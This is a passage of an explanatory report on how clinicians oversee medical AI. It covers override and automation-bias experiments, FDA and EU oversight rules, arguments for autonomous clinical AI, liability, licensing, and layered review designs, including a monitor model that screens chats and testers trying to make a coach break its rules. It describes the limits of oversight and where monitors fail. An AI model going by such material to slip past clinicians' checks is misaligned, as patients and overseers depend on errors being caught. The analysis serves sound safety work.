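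The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since their own estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history also improved performance, which shows that the radiologists could use information the AI lacked.

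Agarwal and colleagues identified two mistakes that fit this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four, from 1:9 to 4:9. The probability is now 31%. If the AI flags the X-ray only because of that shadow, its flag adds no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the flag as new evidence multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:9, or 64%. This double counting matters for override because it makes agreement between the radiologist and the AI seem more reassuring than it is.

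The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test. The AI's 78% ranking therefore measures how closely it matched expert opinion. The experiment can't show how radiologists handle errors that the five experts would also have missed.

The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI working alone, and few to a radiologist using the AI.

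### Experiments with planted errors

To study how clinicians respond to wrong advice, researchers often plant errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

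| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. If these rates hold for the 40 test mammograms, the very experienced readers were right on about 71% of them, while the supposed AI was right on 70%. Inexperienced readers were right on only 62%, because they followed most of the wrong suggestions and did not follow a fifth of the right ones.

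These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice. Nearly a third of the test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also didn't compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to rate.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. With 30 readings in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the very experienced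 readers, but they clearly resisted false alarms better than the inexperienced readers did.

An AI's omissions may be harder to override, because they give the clinician nothing to question. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

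The effect is probably much smaller in practice. The test set contained many more AI errors than a real screening programme would, and the Swedish MASAI trial found no rise in interval cancers with AI-supported reading.

### Whether training protects physicians

Physicians might be better at deciding which AI outputs to override if they knew how AI systems fail. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

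Physicians given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. Those given flawed suggestions scored 73.3%, and their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases. These averages cover all six cases, although only three were altered. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group's top diagnosis was right about 29 percentage points less often on the other three.

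The physicians could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not that the training was useless. It had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue in a reply that what is called "automation bias" is the ordinary effect of false information. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that supports them. Physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally in both cases. If plausible falsehoods from any source mislead doctors, a course on the weaknesses of AI will only partly protect them.

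The term "automation bias" fits poorly when a clinician has no way to check a machine's advice, though it still fits when the clinician could have checked and didn't. A cardiologist who follows unverifiable outputs from an AI that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in one case in 20. That cardiologist is not necessarily biased, because overriding the AI at random would lead to more errors.

### The dermatology study

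A citation seems to give clinicians a way to check an AI output that they lack when the output is unexplained. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it relied on. They tested it with 46 physicians from 21 countries, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions.

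The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the sources so that the physicians would judge the text rather than the source's reputation. Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse.

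The physicians would have done even better by always accepting CORA's answer. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), compared with 608 for the physicians after they had seen its advice. By the override condition, the physicians overrode CORA too often, because they rejected its right answer 61 times when their own was wrong and kept their own right answer only 31 times when CORA's was wrong.

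Whether the physicians changed their minds depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The bottom row contains the main safety concern. Physicians who had been right nearly always resisted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but they gave up their right answer in 15 of 23 cases when one did. A cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct, and a hurried reader may not notice.

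But the 92% is less impressive because the same scepticism also made physicians reject good advice. When no citation seemed supportive, they kept 23 right answers of their own but rejected CORA's right answer 33 times. Only 41% of these overrides were right, although there were few enough that the true rate could be above half. When a citation did seem supportive, 22% of overrides were right. Judging the citations helped physicians choose between answers, but not enough for their overrides to improve on CORA.

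The researchers didn't vary the citations at random, so they can't show that apparent support caused physicians to give in. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have judged its citations more generously. The 35% also rests on only 23 decisions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. An experiment that paired the same wrong answer with different citations would be a better test.

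Every physician answered alone first and with CORA second, so some of the overall improvement may have come from thinking about the question again. That would make CORA less useful than the 12-point gain suggests, but rethinking wouldn't explain why physicians switched from right answers to CORA's wrong ones.

### Explanations need feedback

Many designers hope explanations will help clinicians decide which outputs to trust. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants received the correct answer after each case in only ten of them.

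When participants saw explanations but got no feedback, human-AI teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. When participants got both explanations and feedback, teams tended to do 0.30 standard deviations better, but this result is based on 24 measurements and could be due to chance. The difference between the two conditions is stronger evidence, though it comes from comparing different experiments, and none of the researchers assigned feedback at random.

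The finding makes sense, because an explanation is useful only to someone who has learned which explanations go with right answers. It is also compatible with the result from Vaccaro and colleagues that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations may persuade people to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are more often, without helping them spot its mistakes.

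Clinicians rarely get quick feedback on the outputs they most need to learn about. A radiologist using REDMOD could see hundreds of flags before learning whether the first was right. Practising on old scans with known outcomes would give feedback within seconds. However, Berger and colleagues point out that feedback teaches little when people can't see the features that predict the answer. Practice might therefore teach a radiologist how often REDMOD is wrong but not which flags to reject.

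### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians may also become worse at spotting errors if they rely on AI for years. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

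The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences they had recorded.

Still, the study can't show that using AI caused the decline. The patients in the later months may have been healthier, or the doctors may have been busier. It also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort, since an endoscopist used to AI highlights on the screen might look less carefully without them and recover within a week. Three months of data from one country can't show whether the effect lasts. A better study would randomly assign some endoscopists to work without AI for a year, then test everyone without it.

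Even a real loss of skill might not be bad for patients overall. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share with at least one detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the AI is always running, that gain could outweigh the loss. The lost skill would matter when the system failed, or when it missed an adenoma and the endoscopist had to notice it unaided.

### Errors that no clinician could see

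An expert could, in principle, have detected most of the errors in these experiments by finding the cancer on the mammogram or the flaw in ChatGPT's reasoning. The experiments therefore show how often clinicians miss errors they could have caught. They provide only indirect evidence about errors beyond human perception, which clinicians couldn't find by looking harder and have no skill at detecting that they could lose.

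The EchoNext comparison comes closer, because the model was built to find disease that cardiologists can't see on an ECG. Cardiologists using it scored 69%, while the model alone scored 77%. On a yes-or-no question, overriding about 15% of the model's outputs at random would produce the same eight-point loss. The cardiologists may have overridden more often and chosen somewhat better than chance, but their overrides still introduced more errors than they corrected.

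The clinicians might have done better with information that the model didn't have. Clinical history helped the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment, and it could justify an override. If the 75-year-old woman with the flagged ECG had a normal echocardiogram last month, her cardiologist has a good reason to dismiss the flag. An ECG that looks normal is a much weaker reason, because most patients with the disease have normal-looking ECGs too.

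## Should a clinician keep the final say?

A cardiologist who can't tell whether an AI's warning is right may still have to answer for the outcome. American and European rules both expect clinicians to review an AI's advice, but this protects patients only if the review can reveal mistakes. Some researchers argue that AI should handle certain tasks alone. Medical associations want clinicians to stay in charge, while other critics object that the rules already leave clinicians without real control.

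### How the rules rely on clinicians

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians doesn't legally count as a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA review. Congress created this exemption in 2016. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency applies it. The agency issued the guidance on January 6 and replaced it with a new version on January 29.

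Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. And the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for the advice, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

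EchoNext, REDMOD and Transpara can't qualify for the exemption because they analyse ECGs or images. The exemption matters more for software that works from patient records, including language models that suggest diagnoses. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, concluded that the January 6 version would let more products reach the market without FDA review.

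To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they built it and how well it performed in tests. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. A clinician might then notice that the software had used an old test result, or that its developers had tested it only on younger people. But a clinician who knows that a model is right 75% of the time still doesn't know which quarter of its outputs are wrong. Software can therefore meet the condition even if clinicians can't detect its individual errors.

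In one of its examples, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, provided the software uses ordinary clinical information and a professional reviews the result. A surgeon can check that the patient's age and diagnosis are correct, but poor calibration shows up only in the results of many patients.

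The FDA treats urgent predictions more strictly than long-range ones. It doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted problems in the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions have no time to review the advice and are more prone to automation bias. This makes sense for errors that a careful review would catch, but extra time doesn't help when no review would catch the error. Long-range predictions are also harder to check, because their outcomes may take years to appear.

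The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that hospitals must appoint qualified overseers and give them the authority to switch the system off.

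These duties don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI. For AI in regulated products, the rules now take effect on August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies that start selling a model before then can keep selling it without meeting the duties until they significantly change its design.

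The amendments also let the Commission limit the Act's requirements where the law on a product already contains similar rules for AI, as CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* reports. This probably won't remove the oversight duty for medical devices, because European device law contains no specific equivalent, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* points out. That paper applies the oversight duty to software that reads prostate MRI scans, and recommends sending a case to a radiologist if the image is poor or the output seems inconsistent with the scan. A person can see both of those problems, but might get no warning of a confident wrong answer about a clear scan.

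### The case for letting AI decide alone

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that a supervising doctor will often worsen the results of an AI system that outperforms doctors. Their August *JAMA* essay covers five tasks: taking a patient's history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They believe AI already equals or outperforms doctors at these tasks and could be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

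One argument against giving clinicians the final say draws on meta-analyses of human-AI teams, in which adding a person to a more accurate AI usually reduced accuracy. One proposed explanation is distrust. About three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust advice from algorithms, and highly trained experts distrust it most. Another is that doctors may lose skill as they come to rely on AI.

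In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose it answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 10 wrong. A doctor who corrects all 10 errors but also overrides 1% of the right answers will introduce about 100 new errors, so the patients would be better off without the review.

The arithmetic is right, but the essay's evidence comes from less accurate systems. The table shows some of the main results, taken from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

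| Measure | AI | Physicians or usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings for drawing out a patient's complaints, in 159 simulated visits | 97% | 50% |
| Appropriate treatment, in the same visits | 90% | 37% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first, in complex cases | 60% | 16% |
| Median time to reach the best insulin dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |

An AI that ranks the right diagnosis first in 60% of cases fails to do so in the other 40%. Doctors who rank the right diagnosis first in only 16% of similar cases may not be able to correct those errors.

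The insulin result is the only one in the table from a randomised trial on patients. A wrong insulin dose also shows up in the patient's blood sugar within days. The trial is therefore good evidence for letting AI adjust insulin doses within safe limits, but little evidence for letting it rule out pancreatic cancer, where an error could stay hidden for years.

Emanuel and colleagues concede several limits. Most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. In radiology, AI alone hasn't reliably outperformed doctors, so they make an exception and favour collaboration between the two. A few recent studies found that doctors matched or outperformed AI, including in diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation. Language models can also behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail.

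The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. epocrates objects that the essay's own evidence also comes from models that have since been replaced. This objection is weaker than it looks, because newer models will probably match an older model's successes but may not repeat its failures.

Two of the four authors have a financial stake in the conclusion, because they could profit from rules that let AI practise alone. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. That is a good reason to check how the authors chose their studies, but it doesn't affect whether the argument about overrides is sound.

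### Why medical associations disagree

The American College of Physicians says that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision making. The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to stress that AI should assist doctors. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, says that simply performing a diagnostic test isn't the practice of medicine. The AMA has an interest in the outcome, because it represents doctors, whose work and income are at stake.

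Whyte's answer points to a distinction between reading a test and deciding what to do about it. Whether the 75-year-old woman has aortic stenosis is a question of fact, and an AI may answer it better than her cardiologist. Whether she should have a new valve also depends on how she weighs the risks of an operation against the chance of a longer life. An AI could help her think it through, but being better at reading ECGs doesn't give it a special claim to decide. The associations' position is therefore stronger for treatment decisions than for interpreting a scan or tracing.

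In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raises a different objection, based on decades of efforts to improve hospital care. Hospitals often measured whether staff followed a recommended process, then found that a better score didn't mean healthier patients. Many of the studies that favour AI also measure processes, such as asking the right questions or following guidelines. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model improved clinicians' records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce the rate of treatment failure.

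The Kenyan trial supports Ranji's general point, but it doesn't count strongly against autonomous AI. It tested an AI that advised clinicians, so Emanuel and colleagues could reply that the clinicians may have ignored good advice. The trial's main result doesn't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

A more serious weakness is that these studies use simulated cases. A written case already contains the relevant facts, while a real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand a question or hide how much they drink. Physicians also often grade the responses, and they can't catch errors they would make themselves. Southwick quotes Eric Topol as saying that the case for AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven", and Emanuel agrees that it needs more testing in real care.

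### Review in name only

Toro-Tobon and his co-authors reject the assumption that a clinician's approval makes AI safe. They argue that "clinician in the loop" policies move responsibility for safety from developers to overstretched doctors. They add that regulation is uneven. Device rules cover diagnostic AI in radiology, but there is often no outside regulation of the risk scores hospitals build for their emergency departments or the general-purpose language models used in primary care.

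In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call this kind of oversight symbolic. They argue that clinicians lack the time to question an AI's output, and that a single reviewer will miss harms concentrated in particular groups of patients. The second problem would remain even if clinicians had unlimited time. For example, no single tracing could show that the ECG model tested in Korea raised more false alarms among women than among men. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that communities help govern these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones. A community group could catch this kind of error if it had access to pooled results.

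Nominal review can also weaken a patient's legal position. EU data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about certain decisions that rest solely on automated processing. A medical decision usually falls outside that right once a clinician signs off on it, even if the clinician had no way to check the AI's output.

Others think better conditions could make human review effective. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They argue that clinicians need an understanding of the system, enough time to check its advice, the authority to reject it, and a practical way to step in.

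Suppose the cardiologist with the flagged ECG has all four. They know that only one in nine of the model's flags is right, have an hour to study the tracing, and can overrule the model without asking anyone. They still can't see the stenosis in the tracing. Being able to intervene helps only because they can order an echocardiogram, which supplies evidence that the tracing lacks. A radiologist looking at a REDMOD flag has no equivalent test to order. If the ECG model clears a sick patient, the cardiologist has no particular reason to order the echocardiogram.

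The four conditions work better for a hospital than for an individual clinician. Staff who know the model's pooled error rates, have time to investigate them and can pause the model may catch errors that no clinician could see in a single case. Van de Sande and colleagues seem to recognise this, since their framework covers a system from purchase to retirement and doesn't rely on individual vigilance. For undetectable errors, the framework should also require access to evidence that is independent of the AI's output and the data it used.

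### Who answers for the mistake

The thyroid example from *Clinician in the loop* shows how liability can distort a doctor's judgement. Suppose an endocrinologist judges 100 nodules to be benign cysts, an AI rates them all as highly suspicious, and five are cancer. Overriding every flag spares 95 people a needless biopsy but delays five diagnoses, and each of those five patients' records will show that the doctor dismissed a warning. Accepting every flag leads to 95 needless biopsies, for which few patients are likely to sue. An endocrinologist who is right 95% of the time therefore has a legal incentive to accept the AI's flags.

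If an AI wrongly clears a scan and the radiologist agrees, the radiologist may share the blame for a cancer that nobody could have seen. In *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, Lawton and colleagues warn that doctors could unfairly bear the legal consequences of an AI's recommendation.

Doctors may face less legal risk than they fear if they reject an AI's advice. Under English law, doctors are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that has a logical basis and that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that a doctor who declines to follow a more accurate AI isn't automatically negligent, because negligence depends on what the doctor could reasonably understand and act on. Berz argues that doctors should have a duty to rely on the AI only when a responsible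 institution has endorsed it and they have enough information to judge its advice. Some American legal scholars, by contrast, have predicted that malpractice law will eventually require doctors to use a demonstrably superior machine.

Berz's approach would probably protect an endocrinologist who recorded a good reason for deciding against a biopsy. The cardiologist would have a weaker defence for ignoring a flagged ECG. English courts have been willing to question a doctor's failure to use an available test when even a small chance of serious harm made that choice illogical. An echocardiogram is safe and painless, so a one-in-nine chance of valve disease might well be enough to make skipping it illogical.

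Patients also face a difficulty, because they must usually prove both that someone fell below the proper standard and that this caused the harm. Berz notes that courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. This gives hospitals and developers a reason to keep each output and a record of which model version produced it. These records would also help them find errors.

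In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports their argument that the companies are best equipped to evaluate these products. The argument is mostly right, although providers would benefit from moving the liability elsewhere. A developer, unlike a doctor, can test a model on thousands of cases and fix it. After release, though, the hospital often knows what happened to patients when the developer doesn't, so making developers liable would work better if hospitals also had a duty to share those outcomes.

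### Licensing AI like a doctor

If an AI works without a clinician checking each case, someone else has to decide whether it is fit to practise. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) propose licensing such AI much as governments license doctors in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*. Emanuel and Wachter agree on this approach even though they disagree about whether AI should replace doctors. Emanuel also co-wrote the essay in favour of autonomy, while Robert Wachter has argued that the best care will come from doctors aided by AI, and that AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class".

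In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Alon Bergman explains how clinical AI could be licensed. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent test-taker on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. A licence would cover defined tasks in a particular setting. It might allow the AI to take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe. The licence would have to be renewed every year or two, and the AI would hand difficult cases to a person.

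A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would issue the licences. Hospitals and clinics would have to test the AI on their own patients, monitor it and report harm.

This would be a clear improvement on letting companies decide when their products are ready. But the supervised period would mostly reveal errors that the reviewing clinicians can recognise. The exam has a similar limit because experts write its answers, so an AI that shares their mistakes will score well. Handing over difficult cases works only when the AI recognises that they are difficult.

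Random audits could catch some of the errors that clinicians can't. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes a proposal by the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II, who wants regulators to test whether AI can work safely with little help from clinicians. Experts would then check random samples of its work. They would need a further test or follow-up to find errors that can't be detected by rereading the same ECG.

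A licensed AI with a blind spot could also harm more patients than a licensed doctor with one, because the model could repeat its error at every clinic that uses it, while the doctor's errors reach only their own patients. But investigators could pool results from all those clinics and find the fault much sooner than they could find one doctor's blind spot.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on a related approach, in which generative AI devices would be assessed somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the plan to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Neither measure accounts for how easily someone could notice the wrong output. An ECG model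 that only recommends a scan scores low on independence, yet its missed cases may stay hidden for years. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the agency has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### Disagreements about facts and values

The dispute between Emanuel and the medical associations is partly about facts. Emanuel and colleagues expect overrides to do more harm than good once an AI is better than the doctors supervising it, while the associations expect doctors' judgement to keep improving care. A trial could resolve this for a given task by comparing patients' outcomes under AI alone, doctors alone and both together. Emanuel told Southwick that few such studies exist because nobody has settled the rules on approval, liability and payment. But lawmakers are unlikely to settle those rules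 without the studies. Tasks like insulin dosing are a sensible place to start the trials, because a clinician can spot and correct a harmful decision within days.

Researchers could also test whether better working conditions would make clinician review reliable. They could give some clinicians more time, training and independent test results, then count how many of their overrides were right. Toro-Tobon and Emanuel agree that clinicians are an unreliable check on AI, but they draw different conclusions. Both could be partly right, because removing the clinician might reduce total errors while leaving nobody to catch the ones that remain.

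Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose a trial showed that AI alone missed 20 of every 1,000 cancers and that doctors using the AI missed 22. Some patients would accept the slightly higher risk to have a person who can explain the decision and be held responsible for it, while others would prefer the lower risk. Emanuel acknowledges that people forgive a death caused by a human more readily than one caused by a machine, but that doesn't show whether they should.

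If AI alone missed fewer cancers overall but more among Black patients, a trial could measure both effects but could not show whether the trade-off was fair. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to decline AI where feasible, and that this right means little without a reasonable alternative. For the woman with the ECG, the alternative could be an echocardiogram. Patients have no such alternative to REDMOD, because radiologists miss most of the cancers it finds.

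For some patients, the alternative to an AI may be no doctor at all. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians, where patients wait weeks or drive for hours to see a doctor. An AI that is somewhat worse than a good doctor could still help these patients if it is better than waiting. But they would also be the least likely to have a clinician nearby to notice its errors.

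## Can layered review or other AI systems catch what a clinician misses?

If a health centre has lost its doctors, a physician in another town could still check its AI's work. Checking every case in full would take up much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so researchers and companies have tried designs that need less of clinicians' time. The table shows which errors each design can catch.

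| Design | Errors it can reach | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| A physician approves the AI's advice before the patient sees it | Those visible on inspection | Those that need information nobody collected |
| A physician watches the AI live | Those visible on inspection, in time to prevent harm | The same |
| An AI scores every case, and clinicians read a sample | Those visible on inspection, and patterns across many cases | Those that neither the AI nor the clinicians can see in the record |
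| Several AI models grade each output | The same, on a much larger scale | Mistakes the models share |
| Doubtful cases go to a further test | Those that only another test reveals | Confident mistakes |

None of these designs finds errors that take years to appear unless someone also links the AI's outputs to patients' outcomes, as in the drift monitoring described earlier.

### Approving the advice later

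Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE that interviews patients but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent screens each message and rewrites any that contain such advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads the note alongside the full transcript, edits the note, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Google calls this asynchronous oversight because the physician can do it hours after the interview.

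Actors played patients in 60 scenarios, chatting by text with g-AMIE and with two groups of clinicians who followed the same rules. One group had 20 early-career physicians, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. More experienced physicians oversaw all the interviews without knowing who or what had conducted them, and independent physicians rated the results. An AI grader scored the diagnoses in the second row of the table.

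| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that gave no individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Right diagnosis listed first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Overseer's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

g-AMIE did much better than either group, but the test favoured it. The clinicians had no training in interviewing by text or in withholding advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates them.

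The last row, which matters most for oversight, shows that the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. This fits the pattern in the override experiments, where corrections did more harm than good once the AI was better than the person correcting it. Some of the edits may have served other purposes, such as shortening g-AMIE's long notes. The overseers also couldn't question the patients, and doing so might have given them better reasons to change a diagnosis.

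The overseers did better when the mistake was visible in the transcript. g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did, and the overseers consistently corrected them. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely, an error that a physician can catch by reading the transcript.

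A question that g-AMIE never asked is harder to catch. Each scenario came with ten warning signs that an interviewer might ask about, and g-AMIE covered 64% of them, more than either group of clinicians. A good clinician wouldn't ask about all ten, so not all of the missing 36% are errors. But if the patient has a dangerous symptom that nobody asked about, the transcript won't mention it. An experienced overseer may notice the gap, but can fill it only by contacting the patient.

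Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

### Watching the AI live

In 2025 a primary care clinic in Boston tried AMIE on real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did discuss possible diagnoses with patients, so the researchers supervised it more closely. A physician watched every chat through a shared screen and had to stop it if someone was at risk of immediate harm, if the patient became very distressed or asked to stop, or if the AI might cause clinical harm. Afterwards the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient then saw a different clinician, who had received the transcript.

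The supervisors never had to stop a chat. They spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms and rule out an emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

These results are encouraging, but zero stops in 100 chats is consistent with a true stop rate of up to about 3%, and supervisors can only stop a chat over a problem they recognise. The study also left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, where mistakes could be more dangerous.

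Three physicians looked for errors the supervisors couldn't have recognised. They reviewed the patients' records eight weeks after the appointments and settled on a final diagnosis for each patient without seeing AMIE's output. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments (90%) and put it first for 55 (56%).

A test confirmed the diagnosis in only 46 of the 98 cases. The rest relied on the judgement of clinicians who had been sent AMIE's list before the appointment. If AMIE suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, a clinician could have recorded it, and it would later have counted as correct. AMIE was somewhat more accurate in the cases without a confirming test, as we would expect if this happened. But those cases may also have been easier, and some clinicians didn't have time to read the transcript.

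Live supervision makes sense for a first trial, but it takes a physician's time throughout every chat, in addition to the appointment.

### Reading a sample

Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, offers its clients an AI coach to use between therapy sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes how the company oversaw 352,649 conversations in three layers. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, another advises it, and the fifth collaborates with it on research.

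The first layer is design and testing before release. Psychologists wrote the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. Testers tried to make it break those rules. In the second layer, a separate language model checks each client message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If it finds a serious concern, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the client's therapist.

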